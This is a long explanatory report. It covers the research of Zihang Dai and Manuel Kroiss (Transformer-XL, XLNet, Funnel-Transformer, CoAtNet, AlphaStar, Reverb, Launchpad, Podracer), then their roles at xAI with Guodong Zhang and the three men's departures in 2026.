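Attention by itself treats words as an unordered collection, so a transformer needs separate information about their order. The original design adds a code to each token for its position in the segment. This method fails when the network also uses stored states from the previous segment, because the fifth tokens of both segments have the same code and the network cannot determine which came first.

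Transformer-XL uses the distance between two tokens instead. If the segments are 384 tokens long, the two fifth tokens are 384 apart, and the fourth and fifth tokens of one segment are 1 apart. The attention score, which determines how much information a token takes from an earlier one, has four parts:

score = **q**·**k** + **q**·**r** + **u**·**k** + **v**·**r**

Here **q** represents the information relevant to the current token, **k** represents the information in the earlier token, and **r** encodes the distance between them. The learned vectors **u** and **v** are the same for every current token. The first part measures how well the two tokens match. The second raises the score at certain distances depending on the current token, so for a verb it might raise the score of the word just before it. The third raises the score of words that are useful to almost any other word, and the fourth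 sets a general preference for near or distant words.

Peter Shaw and others introduced relative positions for translation in 2018, using only the first two parts. Dai and colleagues also computed **r** with a fixed formula, which works for distances that did not occur in training. This let them train on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with an attention length of 384 tokens and test with 1,600.

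### What Transformer-XL achieved

Dai and colleagues first posted the paper in January 2019 and reported better results than earlier models on five standard datasets. The table gives bits per character for enwik8 and text8, which test how well a model predicts single characters, and perplexity for the other three. Lower is better for both measures.

| Dataset | Best earlier or concurrent result | Transformer-XL |
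|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 20.5 | 18.3 |
| enwik8 | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| text8 | 1.13 | 1.08 |
| One Billion Word | 23.7 | 21.8 |
| Penn Treebank, without a second round of tuning | 55.3 | 54.5 |

On enwik8, a 12-layer Transformer-XL matched Al-Rfou's 64-layer transformer while using 17% as many weights. On Penn Treebank, which has only about a million training tokens, Dai and Yang's own mixture of softmaxes did slightly better than Transformer-XL with a second round of tuning (a perplexity of 54.44 against 54.52, where lower is better).

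Dai and colleagues used the One Billion Word dataset to separate the two problems with fixed segments. Its sentences are in random order, so a longer memory doesn't help. Removing the stored states still raised perplexity from 25.2 to 27.1, so much of their benefit on this dataset came from not having to start each segment without context. On WikiText-103, where long context matters, removing the stored states from a medium-sized model raised perplexity from 26.8 to 29.0.

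In testing, the model was also up to 1,874 times as fast as Al-Rfou's with a context of 3,800 characters, and 363 times as fast with 800. These figures don't apply to training. They are large because the older procedure recomputed its whole window for every character, while Transformer-XL reused its stored states.

*Efficient Transformers* (2020), a survey, treats the method as complementary to designs that save computation by skipping some of the comparisons between tokens. *Adaptive Semiparametric Language Models* (2021) uses Transformer-XL as a short-term memory, but notes that the added context is still "local" because it comes from the text immediately before the current window. According to the ACL Anthology's author page *Zihang Dai*, Dai also worked on Wiki-40B, which used Transformer-XL to set baselines for more than 40 languages.

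### XLNet and the order of prediction

In 2019, there were two competing tasks for training language models. One was next-word prediction, in which the network is given only the words before the one it has to predict. The other was used to train BERT, which Google introduced in 2018. About 15% of the tokens in a passage are hidden, and the network learns to fill them in from the words on both sides. This suits tasks such as answering questions about a text, where the useful clue may come later in the sentence.

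BERT's method has two weaknesses. In training, a special symbol marks each hidden token, but that symbol never appears when people use the finished model. The model also fills in each gap separately. Suppose the only plausible ways to complete "___ ___ is a city" are "New York" and "Los Angeles", and they are equally likely. A model that treats the gaps separately gives "New" a 50% chance in the first and "Angeles" a 50% chance in the second, so it gives the nonsensical "New Angeles" a 25% chance. A model that fills the first gap and then uses that word to predict the second avoids this mistake.

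Yang and colleagues combined the two approaches by predicting words one after another in a random order. A passage of *T* tokens has *T*! possible orders, and training draws one each time. The words keep their real positions, and the order only determines which words the network can use for each prediction. Over many orders, the network learns to predict each word from context on both sides.

Take the four-word sentence "Deep Blue beat Kasparov" and the order 3, 2, 4, 1. The network first predicts the third word, "beat", with no other words to go on. It then predicts "Blue" from "beat", "Kasparov" from "Blue" and "beat", and finally "Deep" from the other three. The probability of the sentence is the product of the four steps:

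P(beat) × P(Blue | beat) × P(Kasparov | beat, Blue) × P(Deep | beat, Blue, Kasparov)

The vertical bar means "given". Ordinary next-word prediction follows the order 1, 2, 3, 4, one of the 24 possible orders for this sentence. In that order the model never uses "Kasparov" to predict "Deep", but in the order 3, 2, 4, 1 it does.

An ordinary transformer cannot do this without a change, because it predicts from the known words alone. Once "beat" and "Blue" are known, some orders continue with position 4 and others with position 1. The transformer would give the same probabilities for both positions, although the correct word is "Kasparov" at position 4 and "Deep" at position 1. It therefore needs the target position as an input. When the network predicts "Kasparov", the state at position 4 must not already contain that word. Later, when the network predicts "Deep", the state at position 4 must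 contain "Kasparov" to provide context.

XLNet solves this by keeping two states for each position. The query stream contains the position and the earlier words in the order, but not the word itself, and the network predicts from it. The content stream also includes the word, so that later predictions can use it. For the order 3, 2, 4, 1, the two streams can use these words:

| Step | Word to predict | Query stream | Content stream |
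|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | beat (position 3) | none | beat |
| 2 | Blue (position 2) | beat | beat, Blue |
| 3 | Kasparov (position 4) | beat, Blue | beat, Blue, Kasparov |
| 4 | Deep (position 1) | beat, Blue, Kasparov | all four |

Both streams share the same weights. After pre-training, developers can drop the query stream and use the rest as a normal Transformer-XL, with its stored states and relative positions.

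The first words in a random order have almost no context and are very hard to predict, which slowed training. XLNet therefore predicts only about the last sixth of each order and uses the rest as context.

### How much of XLNet's lead came from more data

XLNet outperformed BERT on 20 tasks, but its full version trained on roughly ten times as much text. Yang and colleagues therefore trained another version on BERT's original data with BERT's settings. This version beat the best of three BERT variants on all eleven tests they reported. The margin was 2.3 percentage points on RACE, a set of English exams for Chinese school students, and 7.2 on RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another.

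A month after XLNet appeared, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) showed in *RoBERTa* that BERT could perform much better if it was trained differently. They kept its fill-in-the-gap task but used larger batches, more data and longer training. They also hid different words each time a passage came up, and dropped BERT's second task, predicting whether two passages belonged together.

The table combines figures from the two papers. SQuAD 2.0 tests whether a model can find the answer to a question in a passage or detect that the passage doesn't contain one. MNLI tests whether it can determine if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and SST-2 tests whether it can classify film reviews as positive or negative. The number of training sequences is the batch size multiplied by the number of steps. The 13 GB and 16 GB figures refer to essentially the same books and Wikipedia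 text.

| Model | Training text | Sequences, millions | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 13 GB | 256 | 81.8 | 86.6 | 93.7 |
| BERT, best of three variants | 13 GB | 256 | 85.5 | 87.3 | 94.0 |
| XLNet, BERT's data | 13 GB | 256 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 94.4 |
| RoBERTa, BERT's data | 16 GB | about 800 | 87.3 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| XLNet, first full version | 126 GB | about 1,000 | 88.8 | 89.8 | 95.6 |
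| RoBERTa, full version | 160 GB | about 4,000 | 89.4 | 90.2 | 96.4 |
| XLNet, final version | 158 GB | about 4,000 | 90.6 | 90.8 | 97.0 |

The first full XLNet beat the original BERT by 7.0 points on SQuAD 2.0. Better variants of BERT account for 3.7 of these points, XLNet's method for 2.3, and extra data with longer training for 1.0. The extra data and training account for a larger share of the gain on MNLI (1.4 of 3.2 points) and SST-2 (1.2 of 1.9). The effects of the data and the longer training can't be separated from these figures, because the full version was trained on more data and also on four times as many sequences.

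RoBERTa weakened the case for random orders. Trained on BERT's data, it beat the comparable XLNet on MNLI and SST-2 and came within half a point of it on SQuAD 2.0, but RoBERTa had seen about three times as many sequences. The full RoBERTa beat the first full XLNet on all three benchmarks. Liu and colleagues concluded that the fill-in-the-gap task remained competitive, and that data size and training time might matter more than researchers had assumed. They acknowledged that XLNet and other methods might also improve with more tuning.

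Yang and colleagues responded by retraining XLNet with RoBERTa's settings and about as much text. Training took about five and a half days on 512 of Google's TPU chips. The new version led RoBERTa by 1.2 points on SQuAD 2.0, 0.6 on MNLI and 2.2 on RACE, but fell slightly behind on two smaller tasks. The comparison was still not perfectly equal, because the two models were trained on different text and XLNet's second stream added some computation to each step. XLNet's method probably had an advantage, but a much smaller one than the first comparisons with BERT suggested.

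In a test on smaller models, BERT's base model scored 76.3 on SQuAD 2.0. A Transformer-XL trained to fill in gaps scored 79.6, and switching to random orders raised the score to 81.0. The Transformer-XL design therefore accounted for more of the advantage over BERT on this task, but random orders contributed more on RACE.

### Funnel-Transformer and CoAtNet

A standard transformer keeps a separate state for every token in every layer, even when the task is only to assign one label to a whole review. *Funnel-Transformer* (Dai, Lai and colleagues, 2020), for which Dai and Guokun Lai shared equal credit, shortens the sequence as it passes through the network. Between blocks of layers, it halves the length by averaging neighbouring pairs of states. The shorter sequence can still draw on the full one at that point, so the network has some control over what it keeps.

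The saved computation allows for more layers. An 18-layer version used 88% as much computation as a standard 12-layer transformer, because 12 of its layers worked on shortened sequences, but it had 39% more weights. It scored 85.3 on GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes MNLI and SST-2, against 84.4 for the standard model. The largest version did slightly worse than a standard model on SQuAD, where the exact position of each word matters. When the team replaced Transformer-XL's relative positions with BERT's absolute ones in a smaller version, its GLUE score fell from 83.5 to 81.4.

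*CoAtNet* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2021) applies a related idea to images. Older image networks use convolution, which combines each point with its neighbours using weights that depend only on their relative position. Attention can combine information from the whole image, using weights that depend on the content, but it needs more data to learn well. CoAtNet adds a learned number for each relative position to the attention score before the softmax. It also uses convolution in the early layers, where the image is still large, and attention in the later ones.

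Dai and colleagues compared five ways of arranging the layers and chose two stages of convolution followed by two of attention. The largest model classified 90.88% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, a record at the time. A smaller model pre-trained on 13 million images reached 88.56%, about the same as a pure transformer trained on 300 million. Dai is the first author, with no note of equal contribution.

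### Which of these ideas lasted

Relative position has lasted best, though in a different form. Many current language models use rotary position embeddings, which Jianlin Su and others introduced in 2021. These rotate each token's vectors by an angle that grows with its position, so the match between two tokens depends on the distance between them. Grok-1, whose weights xAI published in March 2024, uses this method. Transformer-XL showed early on how much relative positions help a language model, though Dai and Yang did not invent them.

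Carrying stored states from one segment to the next is now uncommon. Developers have instead trained models with much longer windows, so that the model can directly use text many thousands of tokens back. That matters for agents, which may have to compare details from many web pages. Chatbots avoid the same kind of repeated work by storing intermediate results for earlier tokens while they write an answer, but normally only within a single window.

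Random prediction orders did not become standard either. Most leading chatbots learn to predict the next word from left to right, the task that XLNet was meant to generalise. This task gives a training signal at every token and matches how a chatbot writes. Diffusion language models use a related idea and can fill in the words of a text in many different orders.

The mixture of softmaxes also fell out of use, because every extra softmax requires another pass over the entire vocabulary. Wider networks made the limit less severe but didn't remove it. Grok-1 has about 6,000 numbers per vector for a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens, so the 2017 theorem still applies to it in principle. Funnel-Transformer's shortening is better suited to a model that gives one answer for a whole text than to a chatbot, which has to predict every token.

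## Manuel Kroiss's work at DeepMind

Before he worked on coding models and infrastructure at xAI, Manuel Kroiss built systems at DeepMind for training agents on many computers at once. 量子位 gives the universities and degrees of the other two founders, Zhang and Dai, but not those of Kroiss, and Constantin identifies him only as a co-founder of xAI. Neither gives the year he joined DeepMind.

Research papers show that Kroiss was at DeepMind by August 2019, when *Nature* received the AlphaStar paper, and still there in June 2021, when a paper on the software Launchpad came out. It is less clear what he did in the two years between then and xAI's public launch.

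### How AlphaStar learned StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time, and each sees only what their own units can see. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of possible choices at each step at about 10²⁶. An agent that explores at random will almost never find a good new strategy. If it has learned to fight with ground units, for example, its first clumsy attempts with aircraft will lose, so it will stop using them.

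AlphaStar therefore began by imitating people. DeepMind trained its network on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, and it learned to predict each human action, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. The network also received a summary of the strategy in each game, including the first 20 buildings and units, which taught it to play in many styles. A second round of training used 16,000 games won by very strong players. After this, the network ranked above 84% of human players.

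Reinforcement learning came next, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The training software penalised agents whose action probabilities moved away from the imitator's, and sometimes gave them extra reward for following a strategy from a human game. In a smaller experiment, on a rating scale where a bot that never acts scores 0, an agent trained without human data reached 149. An agent trained only by imitation reached 936, and one trained by reinforcement learning with all the human data reached 1,540.

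An agent that plays only against its current self can go round in circles. It learns strategy A, then B, which beats A, then C, which beats B, and then A again, because A beats C. DeepMind's remedy was a league that kept frozen copies of earlier agents as opponents. The main agents, which DeepMind later tested against people, played at least 35% of their games against current agents and most of the rest against frozen ones. They met the opponents that troubled them most often:

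chance of facing an opponent ∝ (1 − *x*)ᵖ

Here *x* is the agent's probability of beating that opponent, and *p* controls how strongly the league favours hard opponents. If *p* = 2 and the agent beats its three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, it would face them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games.

The league also contained exploiters, which did not have to be good all-round players. Main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents, and league exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. Adding both types raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824 in the smaller experiment. Little of this applies directly to forecasting, where there is no opponent and a forecast normally doesn't affect the event.

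The full league had twelve learning agents: one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each of the game's three races (Terran, Protoss and Zerg). Each agent trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's eight-core TPU devices and played 16,000 games at once, so the whole league used 384 devices and played 192,000 games simultaneously. The league accumulated almost 900 frozen players.

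Kroiss was one of the AlphaStar paper's 42 authors. The paper names him among 20 equal contributors and among the 32 people who "designed and built AlphaStar", but not among those who wrote the paper. It doesn't break that work down further, so his later specialty is the only hint that he worked on the training infrastructure. Babuschkin, Yuhuai Wu and Toby Pohlen, who also helped build AlphaStar, later co-founded xAI with him.

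### The Grandmaster result and the argument about fairness

DeepMind tested AlphaStar on Battle.net, the game's official online service, against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment. It used anonymous accounts, and the service's matchmaking chose the opponents. The final version played 30 games with each race, on four of the seven maps then in use:

| Race | Games won | Rating | Share of ranked players below it |
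|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 6,275 | 99.93% |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 6,048 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 5,835 | 99.76% |

All three ratings fell within Grandmaster, the highest league. The comparison group was about 90,000 active players on the European server. DeepMind calculated the final ratings itself, using a formula from Blizzard, the game's publisher. As a check, it applied the same method to a professional's last 200 games and got a rating of 6,334, compared with an official average of 6,336.

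With only 30 games, 18 wins are compatible with a true win rate from about 42% to 75%. Opponents also couldn't prepare for AlphaStar because it played under anonymous accounts. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged that the test did not measure whether someone who played AlphaStar repeatedly could learn to exploit it.

The argument about fairness began with an earlier version, which won all ten games against two professionals, Grzegorz Komincz and Dario Wünsch, in December 2018, although Wünsch was not playing his usual race. That version did not have to move a camera around the map as people do, and it had looser limits on its speed. Players objected that such a program could win without better strategy, by clicking quickly and precisely and watching several battles at once. An early version that used a camera then lost a follow-up game to Komincz.

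DeepMind responded by making the final AlphaStar move a camera and limiting it to 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. It took about 110 milliseconds to act on what it saw, and it could react even later because it decided in advance when to look next. By the game's count, the Protoss agent averaged 187 effective actions per minute, slightly more than the human average of 165, but it peaked at 587, below the human peak of 1,814.

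Speed doesn't seem to have been the main source of its strength. When DeepMind removed the limit in the smaller experiment, the agent's rating fell from 1,540 to 1,392, possibly because it spent its training on fine control of units and neglected strategy. The camera did weaken the imitator, which beat the game's strongest built-in bot in 87% of games with it and 96% without it.

DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), called the conditions "professionally approved". The approval printed in the *Nature* paper came from Wünsch, who wrote that "it feels very fair". He knew the game as a player, but he had also advised the project and co-written the paper. AlphaStar kept some advantages over people: it could select any group of units anywhere on the map and aim more accurately at places outside the camera's view. Vinyals and colleagues thought it made little use of them. Their evidence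 answers the complaint about speed well, but it is less convincing on precision.

### Reverb

Large reinforcement learning systems separate actors, the programs that play, from learners, the programs that update the weights. The two run on different machines and at different speeds, so they need a data store between them. *Reverb* (Cassirer, Barth-Maron and colleagues, 2021) described a general data store for this purpose. The paper cited AlphaStar as an example of the growing amount of data, but did not report that AlphaStar used Reverb.

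**Insertion.** An actor records each step (what it observed, what it did and what reward it received) in a local buffer. When the buffer is full, Reverb compresses the steps into a chunk and sends it to the server. The actor also creates items, each with a priority and a pointer to a run of steps. Several items can point to the same chunk, so Reverb stores the steps they share only once. Because consecutive frames are so similar, compression reduced the size of 40-frame sequences from Atari games by up to 90%.

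**Sampling.** When a learner asks for data, the server can return the oldest item, the newest, a random one or the one with the highest priority. It can also draw at random with a bias towards high priorities:

probability of an item = priorityᶜ / sum of priorityᶜ over all items

With *c* = 0 every item is equally likely, and with *c* = 1 the probability is proportional to the priority.

**Removal.** When the table of items is full, a second rule determines which item to drop, often the oldest. Researchers can also have the server drop an item after a fixed number of uses. The server deletes a chunk once no item points to it.

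**The rate limiter.** This keeps the number of samples per inserted item near a target. If the learner ran too far ahead, it would train on the same few items again and again. If it fell behind, the table would drop many items before the learner had used them. One way to keep count is a running balance:

balance = target ratio × items inserted − items sampled

Suppose a table holds three items, drops the oldest when full and requires two items before sampling can begin. The target is two samples per insertion, and the balance must stay between 0 and 6.

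| Event | Inserted | Sampled | Balance | Items in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor inserts A (priority 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 | A |
| Actor inserts B (priority 3) | 2 | 0 | 4 | A, B |
| Actor inserts C (priority 4) | 3 | 0 | 6 | A, B, C |
| Learner takes two samples | 3 | 2 | 4 | A, B, C |
| Actor inserts D (priority 2) | 4 | 2 | 6 | B, C, D |
| Learner takes six samples | 4 | 8 | 0 | B, C, D |

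After the first insertion, the learner has to wait for a second item. After the third, the actor has to wait, because inserting D would push the balance to 8. With *c* = 1, each of the learner's next two samples is A with probability 1/8, B with 3/8 and C with 1/2. Those samples lower the balance enough for the actor to insert D, and the table drops A. After six more samples, the learner has taken eight from four insertions, exactly the target ratio, and has to wait again. If the actors crash at this point, the learner waits indefinitely unless the researcher has set a time limit.

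Cassirer and colleagues measured the throughput of one server with up to 200 client machines sending or requesting data as fast as they could. It handled about 11 gigabytes per second in either direction, a limit they attributed to the network. With small items, it reached about 60,000 insertions or 600,000 samples per second. Insertions were slower because only one could change the table at a time, and splitting the table into eight roughly tripled the insertion rate. Adding clients after the server reached its limit did not slow it down. The tests used random numbers, which hardly compress, so the effective throughput for real game data could be much higher.

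Kroiss is listed last among Reverb's seven authors. The paper doesn't explain the order or describe who did what, though some research groups list the senior person last.

### Launchpad

Reverb moves the data, but someone still has to start all the programs and connect them. *Launchpad* (Yang, Barth-Maron and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to do this from a single short Python script. (The first author is Fan Yang of DeepMind, not Dai's collaborator Zhilin Yang.) The script defines the system as a graph in which each node is a service, such as a learner, an actor or a Reverb store, and each edge is a line of communication.

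Adding a node returns a handle, a reference that other nodes can use to contact it. To build a system with one learner and 100 actors, a researcher adds the learner, then passes its handle to each actor as it is added. This creates 100 edges, and every actor can then call the learner's functions as if they were part of its own program.

No service is running yet, so the handles contain only placeholder addresses. When the researcher launches the program, Launchpad assigns real addresses, creates the programs and sends them to their machines. From then on, the services communicate directly and Launchpad adds no delay. The same graph can run on one computer or on a cluster, although the version DeepMind released publicly in 2021 worked only on a single machine.

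This helps when a design has to change. If hundreds of actors overload the service that distributes the latest weights, the researcher can put a cache between them that answers most requests from a recent copy. The change requires one new node and a different handle for the actors. In a test by Yang and colleagues, the cache worked better than adding more copies of the service.

Launchpad relies on the cluster's scheduler to restart failed programs, whereas Ray, a widely used alternative, recovers from crashes by itself. A restarted actor loses little because it can fetch the weights again, but a learner has to save its progress regularly. Kroiss is sixth of eight authors on the paper and not one of the four corresponding authors. The paper has no statement of contributions.

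### The clearest credit

A third systems paper, *Podracer architectures for scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, Kroiss and colleagues, 2021), presented two designs, Anakin and Sebulba, for training agents on Google's TPU chips. A note in the paper lists Kroiss as one of three equal contributors among its eight authors.

Anakin runs the game on the TPU together with the network, which avoids moving data back and forth. With a small network and a simple grid game, it ran at five million steps per second on eight TPU cores that Google offered for free. But the game has to be written in JAX, Google's library for numerical computing. Sebulba works with any game. It runs the game on an ordinary processor and splits the TPU cores, often using two for acting and six for learning. Hessel and colleagues used it to train an agent on 200 million frames of an Atari game in about an hour, for roughly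 $2.88.

Sebulba is the closer match for an agent that searches an archive of web pages, because a search engine cannot run inside a TPU. Such an agent would also spend much of its time waiting for pages and generating text, so keeping the learner supplied with data would be a large part of the engineering. Epochal has not described its training system, but Kroiss has worked on this problem before.

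Both designs are still in use. In *Abstractions for Scaling Reinforcement Learning in JAX*, Farr (2026) built a training library around them and kept their names. Farr used the library to train a small language model to play a number-guessing game through tool calls, and the model's win rate rose from 10% to 31% in two hours on one chip. Farr also lists Reverb as the data store in Acme, DeepMind's reinforcement learning library.

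## The three founders at xAI, 2023 to 2026

When xAI announced itself on 12 July 2023, its website listed twelve people: Musk, Zhang, Dai, Kroiss, Jimmy Ba, Igor Babuschkin, Kyle Kosic, Ross Nordeen, Toby Pohlen, Christian Szegedy, Yuhuai (Tony) Wu and Greg Yang. Tesla Oracle's *Elon Musk forms xAI, his answer to OpenAI* (2023) copied the list. In its announcement, xAI (2023) collectively credited the team with its members' earlier work, including Transformer-XL, AlphaStar and "Batch Size Scaling", which probably refers to Zhang's research with the noisy quadratic model.

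Since then, the company has seldom said which of its researchers did what. Most of the evidence about the three founders' jobs comes from press reports and one staff meeting, which Musk made public in February 2026.

### The Grok models and who led pre-training

xAI finished pre-training its first public model, Grok-1, in October 2023. When xAI released the weights the following March, it described a network of 314 billion weights built as a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only part of the network. About a quarter of the weights, some 79 billion, are active for any one token. In a hand-graded test on a Hungarian school mathematics exam, xAI gave Grok-1 59%, against 55% for Anthropic's Claude 2 and 68% for OpenAI's GPT-4.

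The main releases while the three founders were at the company were:

| Model | Released | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | xAI's first chatbot |
| Grok-1.5 | March 2024 | A context window of 128,000 tokens, and better mathematics and coding |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | Better reasoning, and image generation on X with another company's model |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Reasoning modes, a million-token window and a web research agent |
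| Grok 4 | July 2025 | A "heavy" version in which several agents work on one problem |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | A window of two million tokens and training in tool use by reinforcement learning |

xAI trained Grok 3 on Colossus, a cluster in Memphis built with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that xAI's researchers said at the launch that they had used 10 to 15 times as much computing power as for Grok-2. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) describes versions that reason for seconds or minutes before answering. One scored 93.3% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, when xAI took the most common of 64 answers to each question. The post also introduced DeepSearch, xAI's first agent, which searches the web, compares conflicting accounts and writes a report. Time Portal is meant for agents of this kind. The post credits no individuals,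 so it doesn't show whether any of Epochal's founders worked on DeepSearch.

At the February 2026 meeting, an engineer described the work behind Grok 3 (transcript, *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets*, 2026). He said that all 100,000 chips had to work in lockstep, with each training step taking about five seconds. Even if each chip failed only once in five years, the cluster would lose one every 26 minutes, or about every 300 steps. xAI's software stopped working properly at around 30,000 chips, so the team rewrote almost half of it to let training continue through failures. About 15 people worked on pre-training then, perhaps seven of them on the training system. The transcript doesn't name the engineer, but he may have been Kroiss, who was in charge of machine learning infrastructure by that time.

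The press has described both Zhang and Kroiss as head of pre-training. 量子位 credits Zhang with leading it and says Kroiss was also responsible for it at some point. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Musk orders new cuts in xAI after coding failure*, an account of a Financial Times story from March 2026, still called Zhang the head of pre-training. Two weeks later, The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) described Kroiss as the head. Most likely, Zhang led pre-training first and Kroiss took over, but none of these accounts dates the change.

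Dai's work at xAI is much harder to trace. Il Sole 24 Ore calls him one of the most senior members of the technical staff, and 量子位 gives the other two founders' areas of work but not his. He may have worked on model design, which would fit his earlier research, but this is a guess.

xAI was interested in forecasting before Epochal existed. At the launch of Grok 4, its researchers had the model predict the winner of baseball's World Series, and it gave the Dodgers a 21.6% chance, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). At the February meeting, Musk called forecasting "one of the key metrics of intelligence" and said that a version of Grok 4.20 had beaten every other AI at it. Epochal's founders now make a stronger version of the same argument. The meeting's speakers did not link any of the three to the forecasting model.

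### The merger with SpaceX

SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, paying entirely in shares. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to The Next Web, which called it the largest merger ever by valuation. xAI had merged with X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025 (Fortune, 2026), so the deal gave SpaceX both Grok and the social network. SpaceX listed its shares on the Nasdaq in June 2026.

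Musk justified the merger mainly by AI's need for electricity. He told staff that only sunlight in space could power computing on the scale he wanted, and that SpaceX would launch 100 to 200 gigawatts of data-centre capacity a year. Curry (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Rebuilding xAI Amid High Employee Turnover, Founder Departures* that most experts thought the technology was far from ready. They estimated that a data centre in orbit could cost more than ten times as much as one on the ground.

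Wu and Ba announced that they were leaving within about a day of each other, in the week after the merger. Musk presented a new structure to staff on Wednesday 11 February, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). It had four main areas, whose heads Babu and Hu of Reuters listed:

| Area | Head |
|---|---|
| Grok's main model and voice | Aman Madaan |
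| Coding models, with machine learning infrastructure | Manuel Kroiss |
| Imagine, the image and video product | Guodong Zhang |
| Macrohard, agents meant to do the work of whole companies | Toby Pohlen |

Musk wrote on X that the change would "improve speed of execution" and had "required parting ways with some people", as Oreskovic (2026) reported in Fortune's technology newsletter. He was gentler at the meeting, where he said that some people suit the early stages of a company better than the later ones and thanked those who had left.

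### Who ran coding

The accounts of who ran coding look contradictory, but most of the differences disappear when they are put in date order.

Faisal (2026), in *Three xAI Co-Founders Launch Epochal With $100 Million*, wrote that Zhang had reported directly to Musk and led work on Grok Code, xAI's programming tool. The short article, published the day after Epochal's launch, gives no dates or source for these claims. 量子位 says only that Kroiss and Zhang developed coding models together.

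Both men spoke about coding at the February meeting. In the automatic transcript, Kroiss, whose nickname is Makro, appears as "Mro", "Macro" and "Micro", and Guodong appears as "Gone". Zhang said he worked "paired with" Kroiss on coding, and that the company had chosen Kroiss, its best engineer, to lead the effort. This matches the Reuters list. It also suggests that the leadership had changed recently, so Zhang may have led Grok Code before then.

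One report from that month conflicts with the others. Longport, a brokerage platform that also publishes news, said that Zhang led both coding and image generation, with Kroiss as co-leader of coding, and that Zhang oversaw X's leadership team. Zhang's own words are better evidence on coding, since he was describing the arrangement to the people who had to work under it. But they don't rule out shared management, and Longport may have taken "paired" to mean that the two had equal authority.

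Kroiss told the staff that he had long been sceptical of coding models and had only recently found their code good enough to use. His team was now running Grok Code for hours to check whether complicated changes to the training system worked. He called this a path to recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of the model helps train the next. Musk expected xAI's coding model to match the best in the world within two or three months.

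### Zhang's work on Imagine

量子位 writes that Zhang moved to Imagine in the February reorganisation. The meeting suggests he had worked on it for longer. A speaker who seems to be Zhang turned directly from discussing coding to Imagine, saying "we also do imaging", and recalled that a few people had started the team almost from scratch six months earlier. The next speaker referred to what "Goran" had said. The name is probably another garbling of "Guodong".

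By that account the team began in about August 2025, when xAI had no code for diffusion, the usual method of generating images, in which a network learns to turn random noise into a picture step by step. Six months later users were making nearly 50 million videos a day and had made six billion images in 30 days. xAI compared its image count with the one billion that Google had published for its own image model, Nano Banana. These are xAI's own numbers, and they measure use, not quality. Imagine was also built into X, which gave it a huge audience from the start.

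During the same months, many sexual images of real people, which Grok had made without their consent, appeared on X. Governments around the world began to look into the chatbot, Fortune reported, and some complaints concerned images of children. xAI said it had changed Grok to block such requests. When Zhang left in March, Curry mentioned the images as background to earlier departures and low morale, but linked Zhang's exit to the coding product.

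### The departures in March

Dai left in the week of 9 March 2026. Zhang announced his departure on X on Thursday, 12 March, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). On the same day, xAI hired Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg from Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, and Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and needed rebuilding from the foundations.

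The most specific explanation for Zhang's exit comes from two unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times. Babu (2026) summarised their account for Reuters in *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters, FT reports*. They said Zhang had told colleagues he was leaving after he was blamed for problems with the coding product and Musk relieved him of his main duties. Zhang confirmed on X that he had left, but Babu's report does not quote him explaining why, and SpaceX did not immediately reply to Reuters.

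It isn't clear from the article whether Musk dismissed Zhang. According to the headline, Musk ousted founders, but in the article Zhang tells colleagues that he is leaving. Both could fairly describe someone who resigned after losing most of his responsibilities.

The complaint makes more sense if Zhang had run coding before February. He left only 29 days after the meeting at which Kroiss became head of coding, so Musk was probably dissatisfied with earlier work. This gives some support to Faisal's statement that Zhang led Grok Code, but it does not show that Zhang was at fault. Managers from SpaceX and Tesla who reviewed xAI's work saw the quality of the training data as one cause of the delays in coding, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Several teams usually share responsibility for a model's data.

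No comparable account exists for Dai. Curry wrote that Musk's criticism of the coding work at a staff meeting led Zhang and Dai to resign, but the article gives details only about Zhang. Dai may have left for the same reason, in solidarity, or because the two already had plans together.

Business Insider reported on 25 March, 13 days after Zhang's announcement, that Kroiss had told people he was leaving. VibeHub Media, which carried a TechCrunch story about this, said that he led the pre-training team and reported directly to Musk, but gave no reason for his decision. Unlike Zhang, he had been in charge of coding for only six weeks, and there is no report that Musk blamed him for its condition.

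Unnamed employees told the Financial Times that the upheaval was hurting morale and that researchers were leaving because of burnout or for better offers from competitors. Curry also attributed the departures to the requirement to work in the office and the controversies over Grok.

Musk's explanation of the departures changed within a month. In February he presented them as a normal part of growth at a company he said was moving faster than any other. In March he said the company had been built wrongly, compared the rebuilding with Tesla's early years, and apologised to good candidates xAI had turned away. The second explanation fits the state of the coding product better. If it is right, the fault lay in how xAI was organised, and Musk, as chief executive, shared responsibility for that with the people who left.

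### The other co-founders

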